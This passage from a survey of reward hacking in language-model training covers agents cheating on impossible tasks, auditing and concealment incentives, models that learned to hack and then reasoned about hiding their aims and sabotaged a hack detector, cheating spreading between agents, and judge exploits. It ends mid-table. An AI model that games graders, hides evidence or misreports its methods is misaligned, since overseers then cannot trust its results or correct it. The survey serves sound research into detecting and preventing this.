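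Smaller experiments have reproduced parts of this behaviour. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested the first step, in which stuck agents seek help through a channel they were not assigned. Of 35 agents that lacked a key, 11 posted requests for one, while none of the 70 agents in a comparison condition did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on 20 small coding tasks without network access. In their reasoning, those that cheated almost always recognised the conflict, and a third considered whether anyone would catch them. The researchers kept the record of actions outside the agents' reach, so they could rely on it.

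### Why an honest failure loses to a risky cheat

The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, explain the incident through the agents' incentives. In a simple version, an accepted flag is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and an agent caught cheating loses the reward but nothing more. If auditors catch cheating with probability $q$, an attempt to cheat is worth on average

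$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times 0 = 1 - q$$

On an impossible task, honest work earns 0, the same as a caught cheat, while an undetected cheat earns 1. Even if auditors catch 99% of cheats, cheating earns 0.01 on average, which is more than the agent gets by stopping. An agent that believes it is already disqualified also loses no reward by cheating.

Developers can change this ranking by giving credit for stopping. If an agent earns 0.2 for reporting that a task is impossible, cheating is worth less than stopping once $q$ exceeds 0.8. Developers can also add a penalty $F$ for cheating, which makes an attempt worth $(1-q) - qF$. If auditors check only 1% of runs but always recognise a cheat in those runs, $F$ must exceed 99 to make this value negative. Unlike courts, which cannot fine people more than they own, developers can set a penalty of any size in a training objective, so rare audits can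 in principle deter cheating.

Large penalties stop working if the agent can destroy the evidence. Suppose cheating gains the agent 1 and destroying all the evidence reduces that gain by 0.3. Cheating is then worth 0.7, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. An agent that can find out in advance whether anyone will audit it can also cheat only when no one will. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing leads the agents that still cheat to conceal more, so auditors can end up catching a smaller share of them.

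In the July incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden instead blame the small penalty the agents expected and the use of a grader fixed in advance, which made it worth studying. They assume in their model that agents weigh penalties as the developer intends, but acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options.

Training can produce the same preference without any such calculation. If eight agents attempt an impossible task and one cheats successfully, GRPO strongly reinforces the cheat. The other seven get the same negative advantage whether they reported the problem or made things up, so this kind of outcome reward trains agents to keep trying when they should stop.

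### What a model learns from being rewarded for hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that seemingly minor faults in a coding model, such as skipping a few tests, can lead to more serious ones. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of possible hacks, either through additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where hacks would work.

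The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the research project's own code, in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

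The researchers reduced measured misalignment by 75% to 90% by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The reward and the hacks were the same, so the difference must come from how the prompt framed the hacks. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, while a model given permission learns only to follow an unusual instruction.

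The researchers supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable environments, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training has this effect. Inoculation also doesn't fix the original problem, since the model's programs still don't do their job. The result has some later support. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

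Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

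Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a different problem with an empty record: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers who let agents build on one another's work therefore need to reject the cheats they catch and also remove them from the shared record.

### How often current models cheat

In the summer of 2026, cheating was common among the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, five models cheated on AISI's cybersecurity tasks at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, cheated in 12.6% of attempts.

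Newer models do much better on at least one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its published rates with three that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
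| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from those two companies. Reinforcement learning evidently does not make frequent cheating inevitable, although we can't tell from the results which training methods made the difference.

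Gray Swan also counts agents that cross other boundaries, such as one that freed up space in a shared cache by deleting a file another team was using, so these figures are not rates of tampering with a scorer. Its tasks also differ from AISI's, so the fall from 12.6% to 0.8% does not measure OpenAI's progress. Low rates still matter at the scale of training. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs, and if the scorer accepted those runs, training would reinforce all of them.

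### When the instruction is unclear

Whether the rate is low or high also depends on what counts as cheating. In an experiment by Dean Valentine, GPT-6 Astra played chess against a very strong program. The prompt said the purpose was to measure "your ability", and only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the machine, and Astra used it. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated the experiment. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never disclosed the engine in its final report.

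Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition saying that the judgements had to come from the model's own thinking. Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, without a definition, worked nearly as well, and Astra used the engine in one of ten games. None of these prompts explicitly banned the engine.

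Hoang argues that Astra's original use of the engine may have come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task, since OpenAI trains it to use tools. The change in behaviour supports this, because an agent determined to win by any means would have used the engine under either prompt. Astra instead accepted what looked like certain defeat once the instruction was clear. Its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, though the prompt didn't ask it to report its methods.

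Brendan Long objected in a comment on the post that an AI system is dangerous if it needs extremely precise wording. Hoang could try 41 versions of the prompt and see which ones worked, but someone giving an agent a real task has to get the wording right the first time.

Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating either. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after the warnings, although some of those increases may be chance, since each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Under the stricter prompts, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing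 the test's infrastructure.

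## Learned judges and rule-based checkers on the same tasks

Developers have to choose a scorer even when the agent cannot access it. For many tasks they can use either a fixed rule or a trained model, and a few studies have compared the two on the same problems.

### DeepSeek's preference reward

DeepSeek-AI scored R1's reasoning tasks by rule both because it was concerned about reward hacking and because retraining a neural reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

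*DeepSeek-R1* includes an example of reward hacking. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. To avoid obvious biases, it had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair four times with the order randomised, and it kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. Even so, when it trained a policy on this reward model, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

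The reward model scored helpfulness rather than programming, so this is not a like-for-like comparison. A short period of training with the same kind of reward seems to have helped R1. During its final stage, which used preference rewards for 400 steps, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. But a judge model scores AlpacaEval, so some of the rise may come from answers that suit judge models without being more helpful. R1's results in mathematics and programming also improved, probably because the final stage still used rule-based rewards for those subjects.

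### Two ways to mark a mathematics answer

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares learned judges and rule-based checkers more closely. In one problem, the reference answer is the angle $\pi/4$. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule-based checker rejected it.

The researchers collected answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label which ones matched the answer key. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels and almost always agreed with GPT-4o. When a rule-based checker accepted an answer from the strongest model tested, the answer was correct about 99% of the time. But the rule-based checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers can be written in many forms.

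Huang and colleagues added a small judge model to recheck only the answers the rule had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the judge. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule alone and to 57.3 with both. Adding the judge increased training time by about a quarter.

Next they fine-tuned the judge to mark more accurately. On a fixed set of answers, the two versions of the combined scorer were hard to tell apart:

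| Judge added to the rule | Accepted answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Best benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |

In training they behaved very differently. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's marks for the same policy fell steeply and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The fixed test did not reveal this weakness because it contained only genuine attempts at the problems. Gao and colleagues' reward models similarly failed on responses unlike their training data.

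Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of judges with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. Empty symbols such as "{" fooled the fine-tuned judge 29.5% of the time. They also fooled the original judge 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited that judge. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy might find it. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, though one kind of attack worked 37.8% of the time on a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model.

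The most robust judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning that an attack could steer. Each of six representative attacks succeeded against its 3-billion-parameter version in at most 1.1% of attempts. When the researchers trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout training. Since xVerify is also fine-tuned for marking, fine-tuning alone can't explain why the other judge failed.

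### Rubrics in medicine and science

A rule-based checker cannot grade answers to an open question such as how to treat a persistent cough. Developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a judge model decide which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI distinguished two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then compared each judge's decisions with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

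Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of those credits all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
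| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weak judge could happen without any exploitation, because chance errors make up more of the new credits once a policy stops improving. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, which chance errors alone would not cause. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

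About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion. For example, the judge might give credit for recommending only rest when the criterion required both rest and a follow-up visit. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share some of these weaknesses, so the true error rates could be higher.

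The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel's scores. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's reward did not indicate when that peak occurred.

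The second problem persisted with a better judge. After the model's medical training with the strong judge, the panel compared its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

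The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could gain a lot by adding material and lose little if some of it was wrong. This resembles the sorting specification that required the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They could test it by giving errors more weight and retraining.

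*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This may make the rubric harder to game, but the rubric still can't penalise faults that no criterion covers.

### Code that overwhelmed a judge

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, puts agents in a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that combines rules with a judge model. The scorer takes every action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. Rules check details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and the judge compares free text, such as what the reply said.

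The combined scorer and a judge model working alone, which received all the actions and criteria at once, each scored 450 hand-labelled runs. Failures made up 47% of the runs the judge accepted, compared with 1% for the combined scorer. The combined scorer also accepted more of the successful runs, 95% against 83%. With either of two other models as its judge, at most 2% of the runs it accepted were failures, so the rules seem to matter more than the choice of judge.

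The researchers then used an early version of the combined scorer as a reward, and an agent exploited it in search tasks, where the rules had the least to check. The only action to check in these tasks is the final message to the user. One task was to find which contact had the most events in the user's calendar. The agent replied with long template code, full of conditions and counters, that never named anyone, and the judge accepted it. During training the agent had learned to write increasingly complex code of this kind.

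Froger and colleagues fixed this by having the judge also check the style of each message, with the same instructions for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments. The repair was easy because no legitimate answer to such a question looks like code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) addresses an exploit that is harder to fix, in which a policy raises its score by adding phrases that praise its own output. Part of its remedy is to base some of the reward on a rule, which praise can't influence.

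### Models that grade themselves

Some researchers have tried to train models without an answer key or an outside judge. The simplest way is to have a model grade its own responses and use the grade as the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that the model then earns the most reward by giving itself full marks every time, and its experiments produced the expected grade inflation.

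The problem is less obvious when a model judges its own responses against a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that if one network both writes and judges the responses, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. Ordinary training doesn't favor the improvement, so the judge can drift towards approving everything. Self-judging can still work, though. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did almost as well on medical and science questions when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it.

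A more popular method is *majority vote*. The policy answers each problem many times, and every response that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Suppose a policy gets each of two problems right 40% of the time. On the first, its wrong answers are all different, so the right answer wins the vote and training moves its probability towards 100%. On the second, the policy gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, so that answer usually wins and training moves the probability of the right one towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that this reward drives a policy towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give.

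Majority vote therefore helps if a model's most common answer is usually right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote over 32 of its answers to each problem. On two training sets, the model matched the best results of training with the answer key. On a third, harder set, it kept pace at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the key continued to improve the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with several other rewards based on agreement among a model's answers or on its confidence.

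After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model gave nearly the same answer whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to work out how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water. Its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also gave 0, and each attempt earned full reward.

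The two-problem example can't explain this, because 0 was not the model's most frequent answer at the start. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. A change that pushes every answer in the same direction earns reward on all the problems at once, while learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the shared part of the updates and returned when they restored it. This fits the evidence from coding tasks that policies learn a trick most easily when it works everywhere. It may also explain why earlier experiments were stable with 128 or fewer training problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

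Wrong votes cause the damage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training became stable when researchers removed the wrong labels, but they needed the true answers to do so. Other remedies also bring back some outside check. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the winning answer.

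### DeepSeek's proof grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train a reliable judge for proofs written in everyday mathematical language, which ordinary rules can't mark. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained the judge to list the faults in each proof and predict its score, rewarding it more the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

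A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers had mathematicians rate the grader's reports and trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. After they added this model's rating to the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the same model measured that quality, so the grader may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly, even if they are no better.

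Next they trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's score as a reward. When it reviewed its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults. The researchers made it submit a self-assessment with each proof and used the reward

$$R = 0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{quality of the self-assessment})$$

for responses in the required format. The quality term is high only if the model predicts the grader's score and describes real faults. A model that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it explains accurately what is wrong, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Honest failure therefore pays something, as Gans and Holden recommend for agents with impossible tasks, but much less than success.

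As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training data. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the second model check any faults it reported. If none held up, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

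Mathematicians marked the model's final contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results would be very unlikely if the policy had thoroughly fooled its grader. But the marks cover only proofs that had passed heavy checking, with up to 64 reviews each, so they don't show how often the grader rewarded a wrong proof during training. The method also depends on its initial human labels and on faults being easier to confirm than to find.

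### What a rule costs and what a judge costs

A rule works when designers can state in advance what all correct responses have in common, in a form that a program can test. This is possible for numerical answers and for choosing which email to reply to, but not for medical advice or essays. Some tasks fall in between, because a rule recognises only some of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues repeated their training on two more sets of problems, including one on general science where the rule missed most of the correct answers.

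| Training problems | Correct answers the rule accepts | Score before training | Rule alone | Rule plus a judge that held up | Rule plus the judge that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 94% | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 88% | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 47% | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Other researchers had trained the judge that held up. The scores are from each run's best checkpoint. In science, the rule-based checker rejected more than half of the correct answers, but the model still improved by 5 points. Adding the better judge raised the score by another 3.6 points. With the judge that failed, the model was slightly worse than before training. That judge's reward also diverged from GPT-4o's scores sooner in science, after about 200 steps instead of 400 or more, perhaps because the checker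 left more decisions to the judge.

Rejecting correct work therefore does harm training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to check by rule. But mistakes by rule-based checkers mostly limited how much the policy learned, whereas a judge that accepted wrong answers could undo what the policy had learned.

A judge's errors don't always do this. In one experiment on writing authorization policies, which set out who may access what, a judge model did no harm. Where a precise rule exists, it makes sense to apply it first and use a judge only for what the rule rejects, as Huang and colleagues did. Developers should also have a different model or a person rescore a sample of responses throughout training, because the failing judge's reward looked like progress until GPT-4o scored the same answers.

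## When optimisation amplifies a checker's errors

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was accurate on a fixed test but failed in training, so a scorer's error rate before training can be a poor predictor of the harm it will do. Researchers have looked for better predictors through proofs and by adding known errors to a checker and recording what a policy learns.

### Which proxies are safe to maximise

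Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's average proxy reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

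Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because the one room left out is worth no more than either of the rooms counted.

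But suppose the robot can randomise its actions. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, its proxy reward is 0.4 and its true reward is 1.4. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, both rewards are 0.5. The second policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so if two policies tie on the proxy but differ in true reward, a slight change to one of them can break the tie in favour of the worse policy. The same problem arises among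 policies that already do well on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a language model's probabilities can vary continuously.

For a single prompt with both correct and incorrect responses, a useful checker is therefore hackable if it wrongly accepts or rejects even one response. The theorem also applies to learned reward models, which Skalse and colleagues call "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before release.

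This test is too strict to help developers choose a scorer, because a checker with one obscure flaw fails it, and so does a reward model that favours flattery. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts cases where a policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead of washing dishes. Training a robot to wash dishes is unlikely to pass through that policy.

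### What soundness adds

A sound checker with a faithful specification offers something that the theorem leaves out. An identity from Moya and colleagues makes this clear:

$$\text{correct} = \text{accepted} - \text{accepted errors} + \text{correct but rejected}$$

where each term is a share of all the policy's responses. If there are no accepted errors, the share of correct responses is at least the share accepted. When such a checker accepts 70% of a policy's responses, at least 70% are correct, however long the policy has trained against it. A learned reward model gives no such floor, because no score it produces guarantees that a response is good.

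Even when a checker accepts only correct responses, its acceptance rate can rise while correctness falls. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of responses that are correct and rejected drops from 30% to 5%. Correctness then falls from 80% to 65%. This could happen if a policy switches from a notation that the checker cannot parse, in which it was usually right, to one that the checker can parse but in which it makes more mistakes. The change does not hurt developers who can use only accepted responses, but it does hurt those who wanted a model that is better at mathematics in general.

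The guarantee also depends entirely on the absence of accepted errors, which the original checks for *LongCat-Flash-Prover* let through in large numbers.

### How accepted errors crowd out correct responses

Moya and colleagues then studied a checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses accepted and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness, the share of all responses that are correct, is then $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$ regardless of $q$, so correctness can fall. For example, if $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, correctness falls from $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ to $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$.

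Correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing share of errors exceeds the gain from rising acceptance:

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the share of errors has to grow 1.8 times as fast as acceptance for correctness to fall. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, it has to grow only 0.625 times as fast. A policy that already produces many accepted errors can therefore get worse more easily.

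Whether $q$ grows at all depends on how the three groups of responses share the model's parameters. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction that makes its group more likely most quickly. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

$$\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} + \underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} > 0$$

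*Hack bias* arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. It is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same. *Leakage* is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. In Helff and colleagues' train tasks, for example, learning to write valid code would help both real rules and lists of labels, but it might help the lists more, since they require little else. Leakage can also be negative, and then it counteracts hack bias.

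In the simplest case, there is one prompt and one response of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable parameter. The share of accepted errors then grows if the accepted error is more likely than the correct response, and shrinks if it is less likely. Both responses get the same reward, but training reinforces the more likely one more often because the policy produces it more often.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. They varied only the initial share of accepted errors.

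| Initial share of errors | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | falls |

Acceptance rose in all three cases. With an initial share of 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses moved the leakage to −3, and correctness then rose throughout. The outcome can therefore depend on responses that never receive a reward, so it is hard to predict from the checker's mistakes alone.

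The condition describes exact gradient ascent at a single moment, and the gradients change as the policy learns. It applies to any scorer that only accepts or rejects, including a judge model. A reward model that gives graded scores would need a different formula, because it can score an error higher than a correct response.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training logs alone whether accepted errors are spreading, even if the logs include every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient.

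Two teams could train the same model with the same random numbers and the same checker, which tests only whether a program's output is ordered. Suppose the first team wants only ordered output, while the second wants a sorting function. Their runs would be identical, because the teams' aims affect training only through the checker. A program that always returns an empty list would pass in both runs, but it would be correct for the first team and an error for the second. An alarm computed from the logs would have to go off for both teams or for neither, so its chance of detecting errors in the second team's run would equal its chance of a false alarm in the first team's.

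Even if we know that some accepted responses are wrong, we can't tell from the logs which ones. If we label each accepted response as correct or wrong, swapping every label fits the logs equally well. No adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because an update that removes errors under one labelling removes correct responses under the other.

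The KL penalty therefore offers no guarantee, although it does limit how much the rate of accepted errors can change, to at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ for a divergence of $K$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2 the limit is 100 points, which excludes nothing, and the policies in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs reached much larger divergences.

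The argument doesn't depend on how the scorer works, so it covers learned reward models too. Monitoring can still work, because anyone who knows that a sorting function should keep all its items can read the accepted programs and spot the empty list. But the proof shows that developers need such knowledge from outside the training record.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues add this outside knowledge through *audits*, each of which reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Adjusting every update to make the audited errors less likely can also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same parameters.

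The method, *projected audit correction*, removes any part of the adjustment that would change the acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so an adjustment that reduces accepted errors without changing the total accepted must increase accepted correct responses by the same amount. This holds exactly only for very small steps and exact gradients. The correction also has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the checker's reward, and the audits have to cover the kinds of error that the policy makes.

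The researchers tried it on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt contained six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair, so the answer had 12 digits. The checker compared only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each.

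| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

These are averages over five runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, was enough to change the result from near-total collapse to near-total success.

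The projection helped less than the theory suggests. The simpler correction performed at least as well by the end, although with full auditing the projected version improved faster, reaching 85.0% correctness after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

The experiment's setup also made it easier both to produce hacking and to correct it. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints, the same trick worked on every prompt, and accepted errors outnumbered correct responses from the start. The audits were free and never wrong, because a program could compute the full answer. A developer with such a program would use it as the checker, so on a real task the auditor would be a person or a more expensive scorer, and any systematic mistakes it made would affect the correction.

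### Seven flawed checkers and an exact answer

Most experiments on reward hacking measure the true reward with a larger test suite or a stronger model, either of which can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every response. The task is to explain why a set of authorization rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

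A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are. The program, called an *oracle*, finds every sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. It then compares the features that an explanation cites with these sets. *Precision* $P$ is the share of cited features that appear in any of the sets, and *recall* $R$ is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites. The true reward, apart from penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision, is

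$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, and its explanations then had a true reward of 0.731. They trained copies of it for 150 steps with seven types of flawed checker and, for comparison, with the exact reward. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Selection error | True reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
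| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | improved |
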